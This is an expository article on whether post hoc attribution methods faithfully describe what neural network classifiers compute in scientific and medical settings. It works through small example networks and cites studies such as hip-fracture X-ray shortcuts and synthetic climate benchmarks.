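# Faithfulness of explanations of neural networks in scientific classification

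## What is being explained, and when is the explanation faithful?

A neural network classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes using numerical weights, which a training algorithm fits to labelled examples. Physicists use such networks to sort the sprays of particles from collisions, chemists to sort molecules, biologists to sort DNA sequences and doctors to sort scans. Scientists can learn very little about what a network relies on by reading its weights one by one, so researchers have developed separate methods for explaining a network after it is trained. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the network computes, whether or not experts in the field find it plausible.

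A network's accuracy does not show what it has learned. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a network to detect fractures using 17,587 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. It reached an AUC of 0.78. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a classifier scores a random X-ray with a fracture above a random one without; guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Other classifiers trained on the same images identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and the scans that a doctor had ordered as a priority with an AUC of 0.79. Both variables are correlated with fractures, possibly because staff send patients with a suspected fracture to different departments and so to different machines. A classifier given only the hospital's records of how each scan came about,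 without the images, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, higher than the network trained on the X-rays.

To find out whether the network had exploited such circumstances, Badgeley and colleagues tested the same network on matched X-rays, pairing each one that showed a fracture with one from a similar patient without a fracture. Matching patients on age and sex hardly changed the AUC (0.76). Also matching on body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67. Adding the hospital variables, including the scanner, lowered it to 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), which is no better than guessing. The network had been picking up traces of the patient's condition and the hospital's routine, and hardly any of its success came from the fracture itself. The effect of the scanner alone is unknown because the last step matched on all the hospital variables together.

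A hip-fracture network that William Gale and colleagues had trained on Australian data did better. When Badgeley and colleagues put it through the same procedure, its AUC stayed at 0.99. Gale's network had twice as many training images as the New York network, and it worked on a sharp crop of the hip joint rather than a shrunken version of the whole film. However, the Australian records contained fewer variables to match on.

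The problem has persisted since 2019. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) blanked out a box around the lungs in chest X-rays, then trained and tested networks on what remained. The AUC for pneumonia, an infection of the lungs themselves, was still at least 0.74, against 0.60 for a simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the angle of the X-ray. Medical Independent (2025) reported that researchers had trained networks on knee X-rays to predict which patients avoid beer (AUC 0.73) or refried beans (0.63). According to Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, such networks can rely on differences in X-ray equipment and on markers of the clinical site. The knee results are obviously suspect because a knee doesn't show what a person eats or drinks. A scientist studying a poorly understood phenomenon has no such warning and needs another way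 to find out what the network uses.

### A small classifier

An invented network with two inputs is enough to show what there is to explain. Let x₁ be the width in millimetres of a dark line across the bone, and x₂ the brightness of the film's background, which in this example depends on the scanner. From these inputs the network computes two intermediate quantities, its hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − 2)

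h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 1)

The function max(0, ·) leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. Its name is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and most of the networks that scientists take apart use it or something close to it. The output is

z = h₁ + 3h₂ − 2.

This z is the logit, the network's raw score for the class "fracture", and the formula 1/(1 + e^−z) turns it into a probability. The decision function is the whole rule that computes z from x₁ and x₂. The predicted class changes where z crosses a threshold, here z = 0, which corresponds to a probability of one half. Doctors who worry about missed fractures may prefer a lower threshold. Moving the threshold doesn't change the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. In a real network, the training algorithm sets the weights, and there are far too many hidden units to write out like this.

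In this field, "feature" can mean either a measured input, such as x₂, or a quantity that the network computes internally, such as h₂. In the hip-fracture study, the scanner model and the patient's age are features in the first sense. The 2,048 numbers that the network computed from each image are features in the second sense, and nobody chose what they should stand for. Explanations in terms of input features therefore answer different questions from explanations in terms of internal ones.

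For a film with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the first hidden unit is 0, the second is 1, and the logit is 1, so the network classifies the film as a fracture with a probability of 0.73. A post hoc explanation is one that a separate method produces after training. The most common form is an attribution, which assigns each input feature a number meant to give its importance to the output. For this film, a good attribution assigns all the importance to the background and none to the dark line. A deletion test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the output or the accuracy falls. Here, setting x₂ to zero lowers the logit from 1 to −2, so the network no longer classifies the film as a fracture, while setting x₁ to zero changes nothing.

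Another kind of explanation replaces the network with a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate its outputs. For example, when x₁ is below 2 and x₂ is above 1, the formula 3x₂ − 5 gives exactly the network's logit, and a reader can understand it at a glance. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known post hoc methods, as simple models fitted to predict a network's behaviour around one input.

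The formula fails for a second film, with x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 0. This film also has a logit of 1, but the dark line accounts for all of it, and the network's behaviour nearby follows x₁ − 4. A local explanation concerns a single output, and a global one concerns the whole network. Both formulas are correct local explanations, but either would be badly wrong as a global one. This matters in science because scientists usually want the general rule, while explanations often cover one input at a time.

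For a network this small, the three equations above are the global explanation. Schuster and Boge (2025) point out in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that a complete description of a large network is perfectly faithful but impossible for a person to follow, so any explanation people can use has to leave something out. They add that many post hoc methods infer everything from inputs and outputs, without using the weights. The resulting explanation may then describe a correlation in the data, or a by-product of the method, instead of the computation that produced the answer.

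### Faithful and plausible

Suppose a radiologist views the first film with a heat map, which shows an attribution as an overlay on the image. A map that highlights the dark line across the bone will look right to her, even though the line had no influence on the score. The correct map highlights the background, and it will look to her like a malfunction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), whose terms are now used well beyond language processing, calls an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people and faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can be either one without the other. The paper gives the example of a program trained on human-written explanations to justify each output of another program. Its justifications may be entirely convincing, but nothing ties them to how the other program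 reached its outputs.

An expert's agreement therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The radiologist compares the map with what she knows about hips. Her agreement is evidence about the network only if the network uses the same signs she does, which is what is in doubt.

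An explanation can help people make better decisions without showing how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system for text that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve.

Experiments support this worry. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed images of clothing on unrelated backgrounds and added cues that matched the correct class, such as a coloured square in the corner. They then trained networks with an extra objective that rewarded attributions on the clothing. This raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images where the cue no longer matched the class by at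 most 1.6 points. Training on images with everything except the clothing blanked out improved accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average, but improved the look of the explanations less. In networks trained without any such guidance, some attributions that scored well on faithfulness highlighted the coloured square, because the network was using it. The cues were artificial and the faithfulness test makes its own assumptions, but the difference between the 14-point and 1.6-point gains does not depend on that test.

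Experts may be especially exposed to this error. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students explanations of invented networks, each with a heat map and a score for the explanation's faithfulness, and asked them to rate whether they would recommend the network, from −2 to 2. On chest X-rays, a medically sensible heat map raised the doctors' ratings by 1.81 points when the faithfulness score was high and by 1.11 when it was low. A high faithfulness score raised their ratings by 0.82 when the heat map was sensible and by 0.11 when it was not, and neither difference was significant after the study's correction for multiple tests. (The paper gives the corrected threshold as 0.05/36 but prints the result as 0.0001 instead of about 0.0014. The doctors' results hold at the correct value.) There is much less evidence for the further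 claim that laypeople go by faithfulness, since neither the heat map nor the faithfulness score had a significant effect on the students' ratings of the X-ray networks. Because the samples were small and the explanations were made up, the result on doctors is a reason for caution more than a measure of how often experts make this error.

A heat map can also highlight the right region without showing which property of that region the network uses. Sourget and colleagues trained a network on images of the retina that showed only the optic disc, where doctors look for glaucoma. When they slightly enlarged the visible area only in the images with glaucoma, the AUC rose from 0.78 to 1.0. The score therefore depended on the size of the visible area, and the size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. An eye doctor would find nothing odd in a heat map over the disc and could not tell from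 it that the score depended on size.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that faithfulness is an "incompletely specified relation" between a model and an explanation, because an attribution or a list of important inputs does not determine what is being claimed about the model. In the small network, a film with x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 2 has a logit of 4. An explanation that names only the background, x₂, is true if it means that the background is enough for the verdict, since with x₁ set to zero the logit is 1, still a fracture. It is false if it means that the verdict depends on the background, because setting x₂ to zero also gives a logit of 1. Shanklin and colleagues prove that established tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order for reasons of this sort. Jacovi and Goldberg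 had already urged researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, arguing that any explanation simpler than the model will deviate from it somewhere. The two arguments are compatible, but one can ask how faithful an explanation is only after settling what it is supposed to claim.

### The phenomenon, the network and the explanation

Much confusion comes from conflating the phenomenon, the network trained on it, and the explanation of the network. Oh and Jin (2026) distinguish the three in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. In the hip-fracture case, the phenomenon is how fractures show on X-rays, and the network is the fitted function that turns an X-ray into a score. The explanation would be a heat map or a surrogate. It models the network, which is itself a model of how fractures show on X-rays.

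Accuracy compares the network with the phenomenon, but only by checking whether the network's scores agree with the diagnoses. A network that detects scanners can pass this check if scanners and fractures are correlated in the test set, which is how the New York network reached its 0.78. Faithfulness compares the explanation with the network, not with the phenomenon, so an explanation that correctly traced the network's scores to the scanner would be faithful even if it were useless to anyone who wants to know about bones. Plausibility compares the explanation with what an expert believes about the phenomenon, regardless of how the network works. Oh and Jin argue that even perfect accuracy and faithfulness together are not enough to establish a claim about how nature works.

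Schuster and Boge note that most explanation methods aim to show how a model works, but that a scientist may care less about the model than about the structure it has found in the data or in the world. Both aims are legitimate, but they require different evidence, and a reader can't tell from a heat map alone which one its maker had in mind.

A post hoc explanation is produced after training and by separate means, and it may or may not be true. The formula 3x₂ − 5 is post hoc, and it is exactly right for the first film and inputs near it. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that the claim that a network is interpretable by design needs the same tests as any explanation produced afterwards.

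## How do post hoc methods assign importance to inputs?

Two post hoc methods can give different attributions for the same network and the same input even when both work correctly, because they measure different things. A network with two inputs and one hidden unit is enough to show this:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network that computes min(1, x₁ + x₂) to show what goes wrong when an output has reached its ceiling, a condition known as saturation. The output equals x₁ + x₂ while the sum is below 1. Once the sum passes 1, the network's hidden unit is zero and the output stays at 1. A network that scores DNA might behave like this if x₁ and x₂ measured how well two stretches of a sequence match a protein's binding site, and one good match were enough for a full score.

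The input to explain is (1, 0.5). The baseline, the reference input against which an attribution measures change, is (0, 0), which means no match at either site. Four outputs supply most of the arithmetic:

f(0, 0) = 0

f(1, 0) = 1

f(0, 0.5) = 0.5

f(1, 0.5) = 1

### Gradients and occlusion

The gradient is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each measures how fast the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. At (1, 0.5) the sum is 1.5, so a slight change to either input leaves the output at 1, and the gradient is (0, 0). A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each derivative by its input and also gives (0, 0).

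Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider this a defect. They require a feature to get a nonzero attribution if the input and its baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. The gradient breaks this rule when the function is flat at the input. Whether that matters depends on what the user wants to know. A biologist who asks whether slightly weakening one binding site would lower the score needs the gradient, and zero is the right answer if the function is flat there.

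Occlusion replaces one feature with its baseline value and records how far the output falls:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to its baseline value)

x₁: f(1, 0.5) − f(0, 0.5) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

x₂: f(1, 0.5) − f(1, 0) = 1 − 1 = 0

Occlusion measures how much the output would fall if one feature were removed and the others stayed the same. For images, researchers slide a patch across the picture, and for DNA, they change one letter at a time, a procedure called in silico mutagenesis. Occlusion assigns x₂ zero importance because x₁ alone is enough for the full score. With the input (1, 1), it would assign zero importance to both features because either alone is enough, although removing both would reduce the output to 0.

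### Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and relevance propagation

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoid the flat region by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example the line runs through the points (α, 0.5α), where the sum of the inputs is 1.5α. Both derivatives are 1 until that sum reaches 1, at α = 2/3, and 0 from there on. The integral is therefore 2/3 for each feature:

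x₁: (1 − 0) × 2/3 = 2/3

x₂: (0.5 − 0) × 2/3 = 1/3

The two numbers add up to 1, which is exactly how far the output rises from the baseline to the input. This property is the completeness axiom:

Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

Occlusion lacks this property, since its attributions add up to only 0.5. For a real network, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They advise users to check the total of the attributions against the difference in outputs and to add steps if the two disagree.

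DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, compares the value of every unit for the input with its value for the baseline. Let u = 1 − x₁ − x₂ be the sum that enters the hidden unit, and h = ReLU(u) its output. From the baseline to the input, u falls from 1 to −0.5 and h falls from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT's rescale rule gives the unit a multiplier equal to the ratio of these changes:

Δh/Δu = (−1)/(−1.5) = 2/3

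The gradient at this unit would be 0. Multipliers are multiplied along a chain of connections, as derivatives are. Each input enters u with weight −1 and h enters the output with weight −1, so the multiplier from either input to the output is (−1) × 2/3 × (−1) = 2/3. Multiplying this by the changes in the inputs, 1 and 0.5, gives (2/3, 1/3) again.

The agreement with integrated gradients is exact here because there is only one hidden unit. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) finds that DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients well in most cases. The approximation fails in recurrent networks that multiply one unit by another, where DeepLIFT also does not satisfy completeness.

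Even without such multiplications the two methods can disagree, because DeepLIFT depends on how a network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that return the same output for every input:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

For the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. The rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. In the first, the sum entering the last unit rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/2. In the second, both rise from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1. This difference is an error if an attribution is supposed to describe the decision function, which is the same for both networks, but it is expected if an attribution is supposed to describe the internal computation.

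Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output value itself and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, as "relevance". It divides the relevance Rⱼ of each unit among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + bⱼ)] × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the value of unit i times the weight of its connection to unit j, and bⱼ is the bias of unit j, the constant it adds. The common ε version adds a small number to the denominator to prevent division by zero. In the example, the output is 1 − h, and h is 0 at the input (1, 0.5), so the constant 1 accounts for the whole output. No relevance reaches the inputs, and LRP gives (0, 0).

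Gradient × input gives the same result. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that the two methods coincide in ReLU networks when the formula includes the bias, and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) also finds them essentially the same. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) limits the equivalence to networks without biases and describes LRP as complete by construction. But LRP accounts for the whole output only if one counts the share that goes to the constants, which in this example is the entire output.

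### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. In attribution the features take the place of players, and the payoff v(S) is the network's output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is what it adds on average over all the orders in which the features could arrive:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

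The sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and d is the number of features in total. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are only two orders. If absent features take their baseline values, the arithmetic is:

x₁ first: x₁ adds f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) = 1, then x₂ adds f(1, 0.5) − f(1, 0) = 0

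x₂ first: x₂ adds f(0, 0.5) − f(0, 0) = 0.5, then x₁ adds f(1, 0.5) − f(0, 0.5) = 0.5

The averages are (1 + 0.5)/2 = 3/4 for x₁ and (0 + 0.5)/2 = 1/4 for x₂. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, and Sarpong and Commey put the limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. Beyond that, software samples the sets or orders.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on Shapley values. Among all attributions that form a linear formula in which each feature is either present or absent, they prove that only Shapley values have three properties. The attributions account for the output exactly, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of other features. The proof assumes a definition of "absent",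 so it cannot determine which definition to use.

There are two usual ways to remove a feature when the reference is a whole dataset. The marginal way draws values for the absent features from the data without regard to the features that are present. The conditional way draws only from cases that agree with the present features:

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

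Suppose that half of the sequences in a dataset are (0, 0) and the other half (1, 0.5), so that the two sites always occur together. The average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to distribute. Under marginal removal, knowing x₁ gives an output of 1 whatever x₂ is, while knowing x₂ gives the average of f(0, 0.5) and f(1, 0.5), or 0.75:

x₁: [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.75)]/2 = 3/8

x₂: [(0.75 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)]/2 = 1/8

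Under conditional removal, the value of either feature determines the other, so knowing one is enough to give an output of 1. Each feature's importance is then [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)]/2 = 1/4.

The marginal calculation runs the network on (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). These inputs never occur in the data, and the network's behaviour on them may be arbitrary. The conditional calculation avoids such inputs, but its results depend on the data as well as the network. If the network computed just x₁ and ignored x₂, conditional removal would still give each feature 1/4, because x₂ predicts x₁. Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute over this choice. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour marginal removal because, they argue, conditional removal confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland favour conditional removal because marginal removal tests models on implausible inputs. Marginal removal is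 better suited to claims about what the network computes, provided those claims are meant to cover its behaviour on unnatural inputs.

A scientist who reports using SHAP may have used either conditional or marginal removal. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by conditional removal but simplify the calculation by assuming that the features are independent, which makes the removal marginal.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in 2016, fits a surrogate to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. It chooses the surrogate g that minimises

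Σ_z π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where z runs over the altered copies, π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated surrogates. The surrogate is usually linear, and its coefficients are the attributions. Around (1, 0.5) the function is flat out to a distance of about 0.35, where x₁ + x₂ drops to 1. If all the copies lie within that distance, every output is 1 and LIME gives (0, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues point out that nothing in the method guarantees that the copies will leave a flat region.

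In practice LIME often switches features on and off instead of changing them slightly. For images, for example, it replaces whole patches with an average of their surroundings. In the small network, switching features to the baseline produces only the four outputs listed at the start. If each removed feature halves the weight of a copy, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, and without a penalty the best linear fit is

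g = 2/9 + (2/3)z₁ + (1/6)z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are 1 for a feature that is present and 0 for one that is absent. The attributions are now (2/3, 1/6). Steeper weights move them towards (0.5, 0), the result of occlusion.

Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the same kind of fit produce Shapley values, a version called Kernel SHAP. It requires the surrogate to match the model exactly at the original input and at the baseline. In the example, the two attributions must therefore add up to 1 while coming as close as possible to f(1, 0) = 1 and f(0, 0.5) = 0.5. The best compromise is (3/4, 1/4), which misses each target by 1/4. Without the derivation, a user who adjusts LIME's weights has no particular reason to prefer one of the resulting attributions over another.

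### Permutation importance

Permutation importance concerns a whole dataset instead of one input, and it needs the correct labels. It shuffles the values of one feature among the cases and measures how much the network's error grows. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, credit the method to Breiman (2001) and write it with the squared error:

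importance of xⱼ = E[(Y − f(x with xⱼ shuffled))²] − E[(Y − f(x))²]

In the dataset of paired sites, let the label Y be 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 0.5), so that the network makes no errors. Shuffling either feature produces all four combinations of sites equally often. When x₁ is shuffled, the network outputs 1 for (1, 0), whose label is 0, and 0.5 for (0, 0.5), whose label is 1. The average squared error is (1 + 0.25)/4 = 5/16. When x₂ is shuffled, the only error comes from (0, 0.5), whose label is now 0, and the average squared error is 0.25/4 = 1/16.

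These numbers measure how much the network's accuracy, rather than its output, depends on a feature. If a feature is independent of the label and of every other feature, shuffling it leaves the expected error unchanged, even if the network's outputs vary widely with it.

### What completeness leaves open

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness lets a reader interpret each attribution as a portion of the change in the output. This makes it meaningful to add attributions together. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients on a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score, and all other pairs contributed −3%.

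Completeness does not determine how much of the total each input receives. In the example, (2/3, 1/3) and (3/4, 1/4) satisfy completeness, but so do (0, 1) and even (100, −99). An attribution that satisfies completeness also may not predict the effect of removing a feature. Integrated gradients assign x₂ a third of the total, yet removing x₂ does not change the output.

The remaining freedom can be seen as a choice of path from the baseline to the input. Adding up the gradient along any such path gives a complete attribution. Raising x₁ first and then x₂ gives (1, 0), while the opposite order gives (0.5, 0.5). Shapley values are the average of these two attributions, and integrated gradients use the diagonal path. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the diagonal because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. They concede that averaging over several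 paths, as Shapley values do, can also treat them alike.

The difference is larger for the function min(x₁, x₂), which is high only if both inputs are high. For the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, the smaller input, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective". Biologists may meet this case in a network that detects whether two binding sites occur together. DeepLIFT's rescale rule also credits only the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions separately and splits the credit equally.

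Other axioms narrow the choice without removing it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) includes the dummy axiom, which requires that an input with no effect on the function get zero credit. Both inputs in the example have an effect, so the axiom does not determine how to divide the credit between them.

### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients for the same network and the same input change with the baseline:

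| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the baseline (0.5, 0), the sum of the inputs along the line is 0.5 + α, which reaches 1 at α = 1/2. Both inputs change by 0.5, so each gets 0.5 × 1/2 = 1/4. All four rows satisfy completeness, but each accounts for a different change in the output. The last row compares the input with a sequence that has only the first site, and there is no change to account for because the two score the same.

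Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and produces an output near zero, such as a black image. Sarpong and Commey consider a black baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average one. The choice can be serious because integrated gradients multiply by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a black pixel gets zero against a black baseline however strongly the network depends on it. A dark fracture line on an X-ray could therefore be missing from the heat map.

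For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues obtained sensible results with two baselines. One gives every position the background frequencies of the four letters, which in their simulated data were 0.3 for A and T and 0.2 for C and G. The other is a set of shuffled copies of the sequence, and they average the attributions over these copies. With several baselines, completeness means that the attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines (*Integrated Gradient Correlation*, 2024). Shuffling keeps the composition of the sequence but destroys the order of its letters, so comparing against shuffled copies isolates the effect of order. In the study of molecules, the baseline sets all atom features to zero, including the ones that identify the element. The 46% from bonded pairs is therefore a share of the difference between a real molecule and an input that no molecule could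 produce.

### How the methods relate

Sarpong and Commey organise attribution methods by five choices. A value function defines the output when features are absent, which is the main choice in SHAP. The reference, or baseline, matters for nearly every method. A path distinguishes integrated gradients from their relatives, a distribution of altered inputs defines "nearby" for LIME, and a conservation rule tells LRP and DeepLIFT how to divide a quantity among units. Applied to the example with the baseline (0, 0), the methods measure the following:

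| Method | What the numbers measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a slight change | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, small neighbourhood | Slope of the best linear fit nearby | 0 | 0 |
| LRP | Share of the output after constants take theirs | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | Loss when one feature goes and the other stays | 1/2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients; DeepLIFT, rescale rule | Share of the rise when both features grow in step | 2/3 | 1/3 |
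| Shapley values | Average gain over all orders of arrival | 3/4 | 1/4 |

An input's importance depends on which of these quantities is meant and which output is being explained. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a network whose logit is x₁ + x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0). For the input (50, 0), the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and x₁ accounts for the whole increase of 0.5. For (100, 100), the increase is the same, but the two inputs share it equally, so x₁ accounts for 0.25. Its contribution to the logit has doubled from 50 to 100, while its contribution to the probability has halved. They recommend explaining the logit.

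Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They argue that such a disagreement is evidence about the network only if the methods share a value function, baseline, path and distribution of altered inputs. Agreement can also mislead. In the example, the gradient and LRP both give (0, 0), the gradient because the function is flat at the input and LRP because the constant absorbs all the relevance, yet the output would fall from 1 to 0 if both inputs returned to the baseline.

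## How do the methods perform when the function is known?

To score an explanation, researchers need a case in which they already know the right answer. Sometimes they know the function, meaning the formula that the network computes or that they trained it to match, so they can calculate how much each input contributes. In other cases they know only the informative features, meaning the inputs that carry information about the class, for example because they planted a signal in an image, a molecule or a DNA sequence. A known function allows a stricter test because an explanation has to get the size and sign of each input's contribution right, as well as identify which inputs matter. Researchers usually invent the function, but in one case from particle physics, theory supplies the best possible one.

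Expert annotations belong to neither kind. DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, maintains an online review of evaluation methods that treats agreement with human annotations only as a test of plausibility.

### Why a sum fixes each contribution

The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) has no single right attribution because the effect of one input depends on the other. This difficulty disappears for an additively separable function, which is a sum of terms that each depend on one input:

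F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C_d(x_d)

Moving xᵢ from its baseline value x′ᵢ to its actual value changes F by the same amount whatever the other inputs are:

Cᵢ(xᵢ) − Cᵢ(x′ᵢ)

Occlusion, Shapley values with the same baseline and integrated gradients all give exactly this number, because the order in which the inputs change makes no difference. The number still depends on the baseline. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Carefully choose the baseline* that an input to a weighted sum contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which reduces to the familiar wᵢxᵢ only when the baseline is zero.

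Even when the function is known, the gradient does not measure a term's contribution to the output. For the term C(x) = x², with an input of 3 and a baseline of 0, the contribution is 9, but the gradient is 6 and gradient × input is 18. Gradient × input equals the contribution for every input only if the term is linear.

For a classifier, the sum has to describe the log odds (the logit), because the terms no longer contribute separately once the log odds are converted to a probability. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) therefore compares LIME and SHAP with the terms that make up the log odds in two simple classifiers, logistic regression and naive Bayes.

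### An artificial climate

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built an artificial climate on this principle. The inputs are a million synthetic monthly maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points. The values are deviations from the seasonal average, so zero is a natural baseline. Their correlations match those in real observations. Each grid point has its own term, a piecewise linear function with five break points that passes through zero, and neighbouring points have similar terms. The sum of all 458 terms represents a feature of a region's climate.

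A fully connected network with six hidden layers learned this function from 900,000 maps. On the other 100,000, its predictions accounted for slightly more than 99% of the variation in the output (R²). A linear regression accounted for only 65%, so the task requires a nonlinear model.

For every test map, Mamalakis and colleagues calculated the correlation between each method's attributions and the true contributions. The correlations averaged about 0.8 for gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and the basic rule of LRP. Gradient × input and the basic LRP rule are equivalent in this network, so their scores count as one result. The average was almost 0 for the plain gradient and for a version that averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. A scientist would therefore have learned almost nothing about the contributions by reading the gradient as a map of them, although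 it may still correctly show where a slight warming would change the output.

### Methods that lose the sign

A popular variant of LRP, the α1β0 rule, did worse because it passes relevance back only along connections that raised the value of the next unit. A small network shows the consequence:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(2x₂)

f = h₁ − h₂

For positive inputs, f is x₁ − x₂. With the input (3, 1) and a baseline of zero, the output is 2 and the true contributions are 3 and −1. The α1β0 rule assigns the whole output to h₁ because h₂ lowered the output. It divides the 2 between the inputs of h₁ in the ratio 3:1, which gives 1.5 and 0.5, so x₂ appears to have raised the output when it actually lowered it. The basic rule gives the correct 3 and −1.

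The α1β0 rule made the same error in the artificial climate. On one map with a positive output, it marked the entire Atlantic as contributing positively, when the true contribution was negative. Its attributions for this map had a correlation of only about 0.58 even with the absolute values of the true contributions. Deep Taylor decomposition, a closely related method, gave similar results and is undefined for negative outputs.

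In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) designed a classification task in which the sign of a pixel's contribution always matters. Each image has 65 × 65 black or white pixels and contains circular and square frames of random number, size and position. The network decides which shape covers more area. Relative to a blank image, each pixel in a square frame adds 1 to the difference in area, each pixel in a circular frame subtracts 1, and the rest contribute nothing. The network is convolutional, meaning it passes small filters across the image. After training on 450,000 images, it classified just over 99% of 50,000 new ones correctly.

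On the images that Mamalakis and colleagues discuss in detail, the maps from α1β0 and deep Taylor decomposition correlated with the truth at only 0.1 to 0.2, because both methods gave the two shapes the same sign. PatternAttribution, which first estimates the part of the input that carries the signal, reached about 0.4 and also confused the signs. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and Deep SHAP (which approximates Shapley values layer by layer) got most signs right but reached only 0.5 to 0.6. Their maps were noisy, partly because slopes in deep networks can vary almost at random from one pixel to the next. Another network, almost twice as deep, counted long bands of moist air in climate simulations, and there this noise made the maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients unreadable.

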